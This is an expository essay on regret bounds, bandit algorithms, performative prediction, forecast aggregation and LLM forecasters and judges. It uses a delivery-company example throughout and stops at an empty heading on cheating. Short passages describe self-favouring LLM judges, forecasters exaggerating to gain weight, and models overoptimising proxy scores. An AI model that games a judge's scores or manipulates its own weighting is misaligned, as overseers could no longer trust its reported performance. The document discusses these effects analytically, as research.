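The usual assumption is that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each day's conditions and outcome are a fresh draw from one unchanging distribution. Online-to-batch conversion uses this assumption to turn a regret bound into a bound on future loss. *Low-Cost Learning via Active Data Procurement* (2015) sketches the reasoning. An aggregator with low regret has forecast well on average over the past data. New data come from the same distribution, so its past forecasting rules will, on average, also do well on them.

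Suppose the predictors are fixed rules that turn a day's conditions into a forecast, and the loss is convex and between 0 and 1. Let h<sub>t</sub> be the rule the aggregator used on day t, a weighted average of the predictors. Let R(h) be the expected loss of a rule h on a new day, and B the regret bound after n days.

1. The aggregator fixed h<sub>t</sub> using only the days before t, and day t is an independent draw. Its expected loss on day t, given those earlier days, is therefore R(h<sub>t</sub>).
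2. Adding up the days, the aggregator's expected total loss equals the expected value of R(h<sub>1</sub>) + ... + R(h<sub>n</sub>).
3. The expected total loss of any predictor P in the pool is n × R(P).
4. The aggregator's total loss is never more than B above P's. Dividing by n, the average of the R(h<sub>t</sub>) has an expected value of at most R(P) + B/n.
5. Let h̄ be the rule that averages the forecasts of h<sub>1</sub> to h<sub>n</sub>. Because the loss is convex, R(h̄) is at most the average of the R(h<sub>t</sub>).

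Therefore, for every predictor P in the pool,

expected value of R(h̄) ≤ R(P) + B/n.

*Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (2019) states this result for convex losses in general. The rule to freeze gives each predictor its average weight over the whole run, not its final weight. In the earlier four-day example with the constants 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the frozen weights would be 0.46, 0.30 and 0.23.

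With three predictors, 200 days and absolute loss, the frozen average's expected loss is at most 0.052 above the best predictor's. Freezing the leader alone has the same bound under these assumptions, since it amounts to the empirical risk minimisation that Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss. Copying the leader is dangerous against an adversary who can respond to the choice, but i.i.d. data don't depend on it. Averaging has a better guarantee under squared loss, where its bound falls to 0.011.

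These bounds are averages over all the records the company might have collected, and its actual record may be misleading. *Learning-Augmented Private Algorithms for Multiple Quantile Release* (2022) allows for this by adding a term to the bound, which then holds with probability at least 1 − β. When losses lie between 0 and 1, the term is 2√((2/n) ln(2/β)). For 95 per cent confidence, it is 0.38 after 200 days, which is much larger than the regret, and 0.05 after 10,000. With squared loss, exponential weighting cannot guarantee the better rate with high probability, as Jean-Yves Audibert showed in work cited by *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022).

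### When the data are not i.i.d.

A record is less informative when its days depend on one another. Suppose conditions and outcomes stay the same for ten days at a time, and each ten-day spell is an independent draw. The 200 days then contain only 20 independent cases, and the bound for freezing the leader rises from 0.052 to 0.17. *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion* (2024) extends the technique to dependent data. Such extensions generally require the dependence between two days to weaken as the time between them grows.

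A change in the distribution does more damage, because the first step of the derivation no longer applies to the days after deployment. Suppose the pool contains the constants 0.1 and 0.9, and deliveries have a 0.1 chance of being late for 200 days. The constant 0.1 has an expected absolute loss of 0.18 a day, so the company freezes it. If the chance then jumps to 0.9 for the next 200 days, its expected loss rises to 0.82 a day, and its expected total over the 400 days is 200. An aggregator with a guarantee relative to the best sequence of predictors, tuned for one switch, would have an expected total loss of at most 113.

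Since i.i.d. data are exchangeable, the company can use some of Schurz's tests before it freezes the weights. It can choose weights from the first months of the log and score them on later months. If the loss rises with the time between the two, the weights are going out of date and freezing them is risky. A steady loss is encouraging, but no test on the log can detect a change that comes after the log ends. After deployment, the company can therefore run the other predictors in the background and keep scoring them all, so that it notices when the frozen predictor loses its lead.

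## When the system sees only some results, or its forecasts change the outcome

A system can score every forecast of a delivery after observing that delivery, but when it chooses between actions, it often sees only the result of the one it chose. If the van takes the ring road, nobody learns how long the motorway would have taken. The choice can also affect later deliveries. Ordinary regret leaves out this effect because it scores every predictor on the events that actually happened.

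### Learning only from the option used

Learning theorists call a repeated choice with limited feedback a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. The system sees only the loss of the option it used, so it has to divide its choices between the option with the best record and options it knows little about.

Imitate-the-best does this badly, even in a stable world. Ortner (2022), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Meta-Induction*, points out that the best option may do poorly in its first few trials and never get another. Suppose deliveries are late 20 per cent of the time on route A and 40 per cent on route B, and the system tries each route once before copying the leader. The probability that A is late and B is on time is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. In that case, B's share of late deliveries always stays below A's 100 per cent, so the system never uses A again and has, on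 average, 0.2 more late deliveries a day than it would on A. With full feedback, the system would keep scoring A, which would soon take the lead.

The algorithm EXP3 avoids this by choosing at random and estimating the losses it did not see. When it draws an option that had probability p and observes a loss of ℓ, it records an estimated loss of ℓ/p for that option and zero for all the others. For example, a route with probability 0.2 and a loss of 0.6 gets an estimate of 3 when it is drawn, about one day in five, and 0 otherwise, so the estimate averages 0.6, the true loss. EXP3 then applies exponential weighting to the totals of these estimates.

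Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, derive its regret bound by tracking the sum of the weights, as in the proof for full feedback. The estimates are noisier than real scores, especially for rarely used options. With K options, this changes the term ηn/8 to ηKn/2. If the losses do not depend on earlier choices,

expected regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηKn/2,

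and the best η gives √(2nK ln K). For ten options and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 215, or 0.21 per round, compared with 0.034 for full feedback. The system would need 40 times as many rounds to get the same guaranteed rate. Other algorithms remove the factor ln K, but none can avoid regret of the order of √(nK).

These figures are averages over the algorithm's random draws, and an unlucky run can be much worse. A variant called EXP3.P reduces this risk by adding a small bonus to each option's estimated reward and giving every option a minimum probability. With 95 per cent probability, its regret is at most 5.15√(nK ln(K/0.05)). With ten options, this bound is uninformative after 1,000 rounds because it exceeds 1,000, the largest regret possible. After 100,000 rounds, the bound is 0.12 per round.

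### Choosing actions as meta-induction

Ortner treats such games as meta-induction in which each option acts as a predictor and the system sees only the score of the one it followed. Schurz accepts this, since choosing an action amounts to predicting that it will do best. He says that the aggregator must then give every option some weight regardless of its success, and that short-run regret becomes slightly worse. EXP3's bound on expected regret holds without this extra weight, although EXP3.P uses it. Schurz also understates the increase in regret, since the bound for ten options is 6.3 times as large as when the system sees every score.

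The extension creates a bigger problem for Schurz's attempt to answer Hume. As with yes-or-no forecasts, a single system can protect itself against an adversary only by randomising, and Schurz rejects the assumption that randomising requires. A company with many vans could use his collective of forecasters instead, and would also see the results of several routes each day, but a company with one van has to randomise.

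Ortner is more interested in how well meta-induction could do in favourable conditions. If each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution, the regret of an algorithm called UCB grows only with ln n. UCB chooses the option with the highest average reward plus a bonus of √(2 ln t/m), where t is the current round and m is how many times the system has used that option. On day 200, the bonus is 0.46 for a route with 50 uses and 1.46 for a route with five, so UCB keeps returning to neglected routes. But UCB does not randomise, so an adversary can defeat it. Newer algorithms check whether the losses look random, and they come close to the best guarantee whether the losses are random or adversarial.

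Ortner describes a similar method for full feedback, which combines imitate-the-best with a more cautious aggregator. After n rounds, its total loss is at most 1.39 above that of imitate-the-best and at most 2√(n ln n) above that of the cautious aggregator, or about 166 after 1,000 rounds. The method suits a company that expects stable conditions but cannot rule out an adversary.

### Many advisers, few actions

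Suppose 1,000 predictors each recommend one of ten routes. If EXP3 treated every predictor as a separate option, its bound would be 3.7 per round, which is useless because no loss exceeds 1. EXP4 instead uses each result to score every predictor that recommended the chosen route. If predictors with 0.4 of the weight recommend the ring road and the van loses 0.6 on it, each gets an estimated loss of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the others get zero.

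With N predictors and K actions, the expected regret over n rounds is at most √(2nK ln N). The theorem as printed in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey swaps N and K, but the proof gives this bound. For 1,000 predictors, ten routes and 1,000 days, the bound is 0.37 per day.

Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025) proved in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* that the lowest achievable worst-case regret is of the order of √(nK ln(N/K)), which matches an earlier algorithm's guarantee. In their proof, an adversary divides the predictors into about K/2 groups, each of which recommends only its own two actions. One predictor in one group is right slightly more than half the time, and all the others do no better than chance. Trying an action gives information only about its own group, so the system has to search the groups one by one. The result shows that EXP4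 is already close to the best possible, and that the added regret from having many actions is unavoidable.

EXP4 needs a recommendation from every predictor in each round. If predictors charge for advice, treating them as options may be cheaper despite its weaker bound, because the system then consults only one per round. Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) note this advantage in *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making*, but object that both approaches aim only to match the best predictor, which helps little if all of them are biased. Their own method learns how each predictor's estimates relate to the rewards. In their experiments it often beat the best predictor, and it could even use predictors that were worse than random, by learning to discount or reverse their advice.

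### Predictors that learn only when used

Some predictors improve with practice, and under limited feedback they may get practice only when the system chooses them. Suppose a learning route planner loses 0.6 on each of its first 100 uses and 0.1 on each use afterwards, while a fixed rule always loses 0.3. Over 1,000 days, the planner alone would lose 150 and the fixed rule 300. An aggregator that switches from the planner to the fixed rule after 20 days loses 306. Its regret on the recorded losses is only 6, because the planner never improved, but it loses 156 more than the planner would have lost alone.

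*Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (Agarwal, Luo and colleagues, 2016) looks for an aggregator that does as well as the best learner would have done alone. It first proves that this is impossible without some assumption about the learners. In its example, one learner chooses between actions 1 and 2, and the other between actions 3 and 4. Each tries one action in the first round and can tell from its loss which of its two actions is better. If it does not see that loss, it chooses between them at random forever. One pair of actions has losses of 0.1 and 0.2, and the other has losses of 0.3 and 0.4, but the aggregator does not know which pair is which. If it starts with the worse learner, the better one misses its only chance to learn and averages a loss of 0.15 per round, instead of 0.1, for the rest of the run.

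Assuming that the learners are stable excludes such cases. The aggregator passes on importance-weighted losses, which are rare but magnified, and a stable learner's regret increases at most in proportion to the magnification. Most standard algorithms are stable, some after small changes.

The paper's aggregator, Corral, also reduces its use of a losing learner much more slowly than exponential weighting does. Suppose two learners start level and one falls behind until η times its extra estimated loss reaches 10. Exponential weighting would then use it about once in 22,000 rounds, but Corral's basic rule would still use it about once in 11. Corral also raises the learning rate for a learner whose probability has fallen very low, so it can regain weight quickly if it improves.

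If a stable learner would have regret R on its own, Corral's regret with M learners over n rounds is of the order of √(Mn) + M × R, ignoring logarithmic factors. Earlier methods had regret of the order of n<sup>2/3</sup> even when each learner's was √n. After 10,000 rounds, n<sup>2/3</sup> is about 464 and √n is 100. However, Ortner notes that designers need to know the best learner's regret bound in advance to set Corral's learning rate. The added regret also grows in proportion to M, whereas with full feedback it grows only with the logarithm of M.

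Later results suggest that some of this loss is unavoidable. Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues proved in *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems* (2020) that an aggregator's regret must in general grow at least as fast as √n, even if the best learner's regret grows only with ln n. If the best learner's regret grows as a power of n that the aggregator does not know, the aggregator's may grow as a higher power. Marinov and Zimmert proved in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits* (2021) that when learners choose from nested sets of policies, no aggregator can match the best guarantee for every set at once, even when the data are purely random. Adding a predictor to the pool is therefore much riskier under limited feedback than under full feedback.

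Designers can reduce the problem when rewards are random. *Corralling Stochastic Bandit Algorithms* (2020) describes running about 2 ln n copies of each learner, or 14 for 1,000 rounds, and judging the learner by the median of the copies' average rewards, so that one unlucky copy doesn't determine whether the learner is chosen. This multiplies the best learner's regret by a factor of order ln n. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026) instead proposes sharing data, with an aggregator that updates one probability model using every learner's results and chooses the learner with the lowest estimated regret. A learner with few trials has built up little regret, so the aggregator tries it again. Data sharing directly addresses the lack of practice, but it requires a prior over how actions produce rewards.

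### When today's choice affects tomorrow's loss

Ortner states the limited-feedback bounds for rewards that do not change in response to the system's choices. Suppose instead that the company has one electric van and two routes. The hilly route drains the battery so much that the next delivery is late whichever route the van takes. After the flat route, the van has enough charge to make the next delivery on time by either route.

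A system that takes the hilly route every day for 200 days makes one punctual delivery and 199 late ones. Its regret is zero, because with the battery in the same condition, the flat route would also have been late on each of those 199 days. But if the system had taken the flat route from the start, no delivery would have been late. In 2012, Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed policy regret, a measure based on this second comparison. It is the system's total loss minus the total loss it would have had if it had followed the best single option throughout, including that option's effects on later losses.

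They showed that policy regret can be kept low if each choice affects only a limited number of later rounds. The system can stay with one route for ten days at a time and ignore the first day of each block, when the battery still reflects the previous route. On the other nine days, the system can measure how the route performs in regular use. With two routes and 1,000 days, the EXP3 bound rises from 0.05 per day to 0.25, because the system makes only 100 choices and may lose up to 1 on each ignored day. With the best block length, policy regret is of the order of n<sup>2/3</sup> instead of √n. If effects can last forever, no algorithm can guarantee that the rate of policy regret will shrink.

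### Forecasts that influence events

A forecast can affect events even if the system takes no other action. Suppose the depot loads vans last when the system expects them to be late, so that a forecast of p makes the actual chance of a late delivery 0.2 + 0.6p. The only accurate forecast is 0.5, which has an expected squared loss of 0.25. A forecast of 0 has a lower expected loss of 0.2, because it makes only 20 per cent of deliveries late. A forecast of 1 has the same loss, because it makes 80 per cent late.

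The inaccurate forecasts therefore do better under a proper loss, because they make events easier to predict. A system that searched for the forecast with the lowest loss could also make most deliveries late, since the loss does not distinguish between 0 and 1. Ordinary regret does not measure these effects. If the system always forecasts 0.5, a predictor that always forecasts 0 has a recorded loss of 0.5 a day, although following it would reduce the loss to 0.2.

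Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem performative prediction in 2020. They call a predictor performatively stable if it is the best one for the data its use produces, and performatively optimal if no other predictor would have a lower loss if used instead. In the example, 0.5 is stable, while 0 and 1 are optimal. The researchers also proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable predictor if the loss is smooth and sufficiently curved and the data respond weakly enough to the forecasts. In the example, a system that starts at 0 and always forecasts the latest observed frequency would move to 0.2, 0.32, 0.39 and on towards 0.5.

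There may be no accurate forecast. Suppose the depot sends an extra driver whenever the forecast probability of a delay exceeds 0.5, and this always prevents a delay that would otherwise occur. Then the delivery is on time after every forecast above 0.5 and late after every other forecast, so the depot is unintentionally carrying out Putnam's construction.

The company could hide the forecasts on randomly chosen days and score only those days. Stuart Armstrong has proposed a similar design for AI systems that answer questions, to remove their incentive to influence the world through their answers. Hiding the forecasts on one day in ten would leave about 20 scored days out of 200. The scores would measure only how well the system predicts deliveries when nobody sees its forecasts, but that is the accuracy that matters if the depot wants to know which deliveries need help.

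### Predictors that want more weight

A company that sells forecasts may care more about its influence than its accuracy. Proper losses reward honest forecasts if the company is trying to minimise its expected loss, but may not if it is trying to maximise its expected weight.

Suppose the service has a small share of the weight in a Bayesian mixture, its rivals all forecast 0.5, and it believes a late delivery has probability 0.7. If the service reports 0.7, its expected share grows by about 16 per cent under Bayes's rule. If it reports 1, its share roughly doubles with probability 0.7 and falls to zero otherwise, so the expected growth is about 40 per cent. A service that cared about its influence next month would be more careful, but it could still gain by exaggerating a little.

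Rupert Freeman and colleagues solved the one-round version of this problem in 2020 by making each predictor's next share a linear function of its loss. If the loss is proper, a predictor maximises its expected share by reporting honestly. The regret is still of the order of √(n ln N), so the company loses little accuracy by using this rule. But the proof covers only predictors that maximise their next share, and a service that plans further ahead might still manipulate the weights.

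### Losses that nobody can undo

A system can have a low regret rate and still cause an occasional disaster. If the worst possible loss is 1, a single disaster in 1,000 days adds at most 0.001 to the average. Rescaling the losses does not help. Suppose a late delivery costs €100 and a serious crash costs €100,000, and the company sets the loss from a crash to 1. For ten predictors and 1,000 days with full feedback, the regret bound of 33.9 then permits an extra cost of €3.39 million, whereas making every delivery late would cost only €100,000.

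Comparison with the best predictor also fails if an early mistake ends the company's business. Suppose one of two bridges will collapse if the van crosses it on the first day, and every option then loses 1 each day. A system that chooses that bridge has a regret of at most 1 after 1,000 days, because the other predictors' recorded losses are just as high from day 2. Its policy regret is 1,000 if the other bridge is safe and every delivery across it would have been punctual. If the system has no information about the bridges, it cannot do better than a 50 per cent chance of choosing the safe one, and it cannot learn from the mistake.

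Guarantees for such cases need further assumptions. Many results in reinforcement learning, which studies systems that learn from the consequences of their actions, assume that the system can always return to any earlier situation. Regret then depends on how long the return takes. The assumption is reasonable if a mistake only drains a battery, but not if it makes a bridge collapse.

Another approach lets the system sometimes hand a decision to an adviser who knows how to act safely. In 2019, Vanessa Kosoy proved a regret bound for a system of this kind that may face irreversible traps. The proof assumes that the adviser avoids the traps and has some chance of choosing the best action, and it covers only finitely many hypotheses, situations and actions.

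Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell instead measured success by the probability of avoiding disaster in every round, which is the product of each round's probability of avoiding it. A daily risk of 0.1 per cent adds little to the average loss, but over 1,000 days it gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster. They proved that, in general, a system must either keep asking its mentor for help in a fixed share of rounds or almost certainly cause a disaster. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, and what is safe in one situation is also nearly safe in similar ones, the system can ask less and less often while its overall chance of avoiding disaster approaches the mentor's.

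For the delivery company, the mentor could be an experienced dispatcher. The system would ask the dispatcher about an icy bridge the first time it encountered one, and could later follow the same advice in similar weather. To do this, it must recognise that ice makes the bridge different from the ones it already knows. Successful crossings in dry weather do not show that it can recognise this.

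## When events supply the score, and when the system scores itself

The regret bounds assume that the recorded losses are correct. A system that forecasts deliveries can meet this condition because each delivery shows how good the forecasts were. A system that writes delivery plans often has no such event to score them against, so it may use a language model to grade them, possibly the same model that wrote them.

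### Tests of meta-induction

In *Attractivity Weighting* (2016), Thorn and Schurz compared attractivity weighting, which uses the regret weights from Schurz's 2008 argument, with take-the-best, a rule of thumb from psychology. Someone judging which of two cities is larger might ask whether either is a capital or has a leading football team. Take-the-best uses only the most reliable cue that distinguishes the two cities. Attractivity weighting averages the most successful cues, but often ends up relying on the same single cue as take-the-best. Only attractivity weighting is access-optimal. It might still do badly at first, but Thorn and Schurz found little reason to worry about that.

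In another 2016 study, they used eight years of data from a Monash University competition in which people predict Australian football results. They concluded that no rule based on past success is best everywhere. Other rules can beat attractivity weighting in the short run or in particular environments, but only by giving up access-optimality.

A simpler rule sometimes does better. Suppose every delivery is late, one predictor always forecasts 0.9, and another always forecasts 0.6. Imitate-the-best copies the better predictor from the second day, so its total regret under absolute loss is at most 0.3. Exponential weighting tuned for 200 days shifts its weight gradually and has a regret of 4.2. The company would accept this small extra regret for protection against sequences on which imitate-the-best fails every day.

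Thorn and Schurz had also found in simulations that a group's combined judgement can become less accurate when its members adopt meta-inductive methods. Members who copy the same leader also copy its errors, so averaging their forecasts no longer cancels those errors.

### The forecast combination puzzle

In 1969, J. M. Bates and Clive Granger showed how to choose the weights that minimise the expected squared error of a combined forecast. Economists later found that a plain average often did at least as well. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

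Suppose two forecasters predict how many minutes late a delivery will be, and neither is too high or too low on average. If their errors have variances v<sub>1</sub> and v<sub>2</sub> and covariance c, the best weight on the first forecaster is

w = (v<sub>2</sub> − c)/(v<sub>1</sub> + v<sub>2</sub> − 2c).

If two predictors have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.2, the best weights are 0.545 and 0.455. These weights give an expected squared error of 0.545, compared with 0.55 for a plain average. Even knowing the variances exactly would therefore reduce the error by less than 1 per cent.

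The company has to estimate the weight from past forecasts, which adds error. If the estimated weight is off by d, the expected squared error rises by d² times the variance of the difference between the two forecasters' errors, which is 2.2 here. With n past forecasts, d² averages about 0.545/(2.2n), so the added error is about 0.545/n. The fitted weights beat the plain average only after about 120 forecasts. With ten forecasters, the company has nine weights to estimate, and the added error is about nine times as large. Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis explained the puzzle this way in 2009. If the forecasters' relative skill changes over time, old forecasts are an even poorer guide to the best weights.

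This does not contradict the regret theorems, which apply to a plain average only if it is in the pool. The company can add it. With ten predictors and their average in the pool, the total squared loss of Vovk's aggregating algorithm exceeds the average's by at most 1.2, however many deliveries there are.

### Combining language models' forecasts

ForecastBench scores AI systems on questions about future events. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, were still ahead of the best language models. By July 2026, several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models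 have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, combines forecasts from several models, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final forecast. The comparison is indirect, because the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024.

The market price is harder to beat. Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. On market questions, 442 of them scored worse than the price they had been given. With so many forecasters, a few would do well by luck, and after a correction for the number tested, none reliably beat the price. A company that used these systems should therefore include the market price in its pool of predictors.

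Tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus show how a track record can help without precise weights. In spring 2026, Metaculus ranked AI bots by their scores on one set of questions and formed teams from the top of the ranking. It combined each team's forecasts by taking the median for yes-or-no questions and an average for numerical ones. It then compared the teams with professional human forecasters on other questions. A score of zero meant equal accuracy, and a negative score meant the professionals did better. The top bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The differences among these small teams were too noisy to show which size was best, but much larger teams did clearly worse.

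The pattern recurred in the summer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the top ten bots and −12.08 for all 274. Using the record to exclude weak bots helped much more than finely adjusting the weights of the best ten is likely to.

Combining forecasts does not always help. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that averaging several independent forecasts did far better than using one, and that a supervising agent could improve on the average by resolving disagreements. But in a tournament on the prospects of new ventures, described in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), the best model beat every ensemble, including one of the top three models combined. The models' performance varied widely, so averaging mixed the best forecasts with much worse ones.

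Fitted weights beat plain averages in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026). Douven asked 15 language models about 254 prediction-market questions without letting them search the internet. On the 94 questions settled after every model's training data ended, the plain average had a mean squared loss of 0.313. Logistic regression, which learned a weight for each model from the earlier questions, reduced this to 0.241, and a small neural network reduced it to 0.264.

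However, always forecasting 0.5 gives a squared loss of 0.25. Every individual model did worse than that, and logistic regression did only slightly better. Much of the gain may come from making overconfident forecasts more cautious. Douven also found a formula that uses only two of the models and scored 0.243, but it can't give a probability below 0.27 or above 0.73.

His results also show that a record can mislead when the event comes before the forecast. Models were more accurate on questions settled before their training data ended, probably because some had seen the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second on the original set of 208 questions, which included many such questions, but ninth on the 94 later ones. A company using such a record should count only forecasts made before the outcome was available to the model.

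### Ten predictors with the same error

An aggregator can learn from its predictors only if they differ. Suppose ten predictors all put the probability of a late delivery at 0.8, and the delivery is on time. Each has a squared loss of 0.64. The aggregator also forecasts 0.8, so it has the same loss. Exponential weighting then multiplies every weight by the same factor, so each predictor keeps a tenth of the total. If this happens every day, the aggregator learns nothing, even though its regret stays at zero.

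An identity that Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, take from earlier work on neural networks shows what is missing. Under squared loss, for a plain average,

loss of the average = average loss − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average.

For the ten identical predictors, the last term is zero. But suppose one predictor forecasts 0.9, another forecasts 0.3, and the delivery is late. Their losses are 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25. Their average forecast of 0.6 loses only 0.16, because each forecast is 0.3 away from it, which makes the last term 0.3 squared, or 0.09.

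Partial correlation limits the benefit as well. If N predictors of a numerical quantity have errors with mean zero and variance v, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

With ten predictors, this is 0.1v if there is no correlation and 0.82v if the correlation is 0.8. At that correlation, even a million predictors could not bring it below 0.8v. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) establishes a similar limit for the probability that an ensemble of language models gives a wrong answer.

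Language models' errors are far from independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in 2025 and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Aitchison and his co-authors found that the forecasts of several leading models were also highly correlated. They tested 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models, on 113 questions. The best combination used four models. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because other models made similar forecasts. The researchers chose the best combination on the same questions they used to score it, so these figures are only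 indicative.

Douven's fitted weights also followed independence more closely than accuracy. A model's weight had a correlation of 0.48 with the independence of its errors and −0.08 with its accuracy ranking. With only 15 models, the first correlation could be due to chance. But both studies suggest that a designer should look at when predictors fail as well as how often. Letting models discuss a question does not make their errors independent. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), reports that discussion improved accuracy in mixed groups but not in groups that used a single model.

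### Whether language models achieve low regret

A designer could leave the weighting to a language model by showing it the record and asking what to do next. Chanwoo Park and colleagues tested this in 2024 on repeated decisions with full feedback and on repeated games. Models such as GPT-4 often had low regret, but GPT-4's regret kept growing on some simple sequences. The researchers then trained models directly to reduce regret, which helped in these cases.

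Language models had more difficulty when feedback was limited. Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested three models on bandit problems in 2024. Only GPT-4 explored adequately, and only when the researchers asked it to reason step by step and summarised the past results for it. In most other set-ups, a model could settle on a poor option and never return to the best one, much as imitate-the-best does. Current models are much more capable, but good results on test problems would still not guarantee good results on every sequence. Exponential weighting takes only a few lines of code, so a system can use language models to make the forecasts and ordinary software to weight them.

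### Replacing true loss with judged loss

Some forecasts take years to settle, and a delivery plan may never get a clear score. The company can then use a judge, a person or model that estimates each loss. Suppose the judged loss is never more than b away from the true loss. Let R be the bound on the aggregator's regret as measured by judged losses. Schurz's bound can serve as R if judged losses also lie between 0 and 1 and are convex. For any predictor P after n rounds:

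1. The aggregator's true total loss is at most its judged total loss plus bn.
2. Its judged total loss is at most P's judged total loss plus R.
3. P's judged total loss is at most P's true total loss plus bn.

Putting these together,

true regret rate ≤ R/n + 2b.

With three predictors, 200 days and true scores, the bound on the regret rate is 0.052 for tuned exponential weighting. If the judge can be off by 0.1, the bound rises by 0.2 to 0.252. More days reduce the 0.052 but leave the added 0.2 unchanged.

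The judge's error can do this much harm. Suppose one predictor has a true loss of 0.4 a day and another has 0.6, but the judge reports 0.5 for the first and 0.49 for the second. An access-optimal aggregator will move towards the second predictor, and its true regret can approach 0.2 a day. The theorem's guarantee still holds, but for regret measured by the judge's scores.

The judge's errors are dangerous when they consistently favour some predictors over others. If the judge adds 0.1 to every loss, the comparison between predictors doesn't change. Errors that average zero and are independent from day to day matter less over time, because their total typically grows only with √n.

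A judge that grades forecasts by its own beliefs makes this kind of error. Under a proper loss the judge is immodest, meaning that it gives its own forecast the best grade, so an aggregator that learns from these grades converges on the judge's forecast even when that forecast is wrong.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

Language models also tend to favour text that they wrote themselves. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than human judges did, and Claude v1 gave its own a win rate about 25 points higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers considered their data too limited to settle whether models favour their own answers. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng added evidence about the cause by training models to recognise their own text. The better a model could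 do this, the more it favoured that text.

A model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better or because the model is biased toward it. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues separated these explanations in 2025 by using problems with known answers. Stronger models were often right to prefer their own answers, but when those answers were wrong, the models were especially likely to prefer them anyway. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this bias.

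Even a small bias in the judge can determine which predictor the system uses. Suppose three predictors are equally good, but the judge shares an underlying model with one of them and scores its loss 0.05 too low each day. After 200 days, that predictor's total recorded loss is 10 lower than the others', and exponential weighting tuned for that period gives it 80 per cent of the weight. Using a different model as judge removes the direct link, but the scores may still be biased towards predictors that make similar errors to the judge's.

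### When checking is easier than producing

A system can improve by grading its own work if it recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. This is plausible for delivery routes, because finding a route that visits 40 shops before noon may take a long search, but checking a proposed route only requires adding up the driving times.

Karl Cobbe and colleagues found a large benefit of this kind in 2021. They trained a separate model to choose among 100 attempted answers to school mathematics problems, which raised accuracy about as much as making the answering model 30 times larger. But they trained this judge on attempts labelled by whether the final answer was correct, so it had learned from an outside score.

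Without such a score, results have been mixed. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review and correct its own answers to similar problems. Its accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 per cent after one review and 89 per cent after two, because it changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. In 2024, Yuda Song and colleagues measured how much models gained by filtering their answers through their own checks. On some tasks, models trained with more computing power gained more. On factual questions, models gained almost nothing, because a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either.

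A judge's errors matter more when it chooses among more candidates. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The plan with the best score is overrated by 0.15 on average. With 1,000 plans, this rises to 0.32, although the chosen plan is no better than the rest. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this effect in 2022 by treating one model's scores as the truth and training other models to predict them. As they selected or trained more strongly for high predicted scores, the true score first rose and then fell.

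### Training on one's own output

Training makes the effect of the scores lasting, because a model's next version learns from the answers the current one produced or preferred. Eric Zelikman and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can work well when the score comes from outside the model. Their model wrote out its reasoning on questions with known answers, and they trained it on the reasoning that led to the correct answer.

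Weizhe Yuan and colleagues went further in 2024. They had a model grade its own answers, then trained it towards the ones it had graded highest. Over two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard test rose from 9.9 to 20.4 per cent. This is evidence of improvement, but the judge was another language model. Such judges tend to give long answers higher scores, and the model's answers more than doubled in length over the same two rounds.

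Training a model on its own unfiltered output can make it worse. Suppose the base-rate predictor starts with a probability of 0.3 for late deliveries. Each month it simulates 100 deliveries and adopts the share of late ones as its new probability, p. On average, p(1 − p) falls by 1 per cent a month, to 37 per cent of its starting value after 100 months. Eventually p reaches 0 or 1 by chance and stays there. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found a similar loss of variety in language models in 2024 and called it model collapse. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that adding generated data to the original human data, rather than replacing it, prevented collapse in their tests. For the predictor, this would mean keeping real deliveries in the data alongside the simulated ones.

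### High scores from cheating

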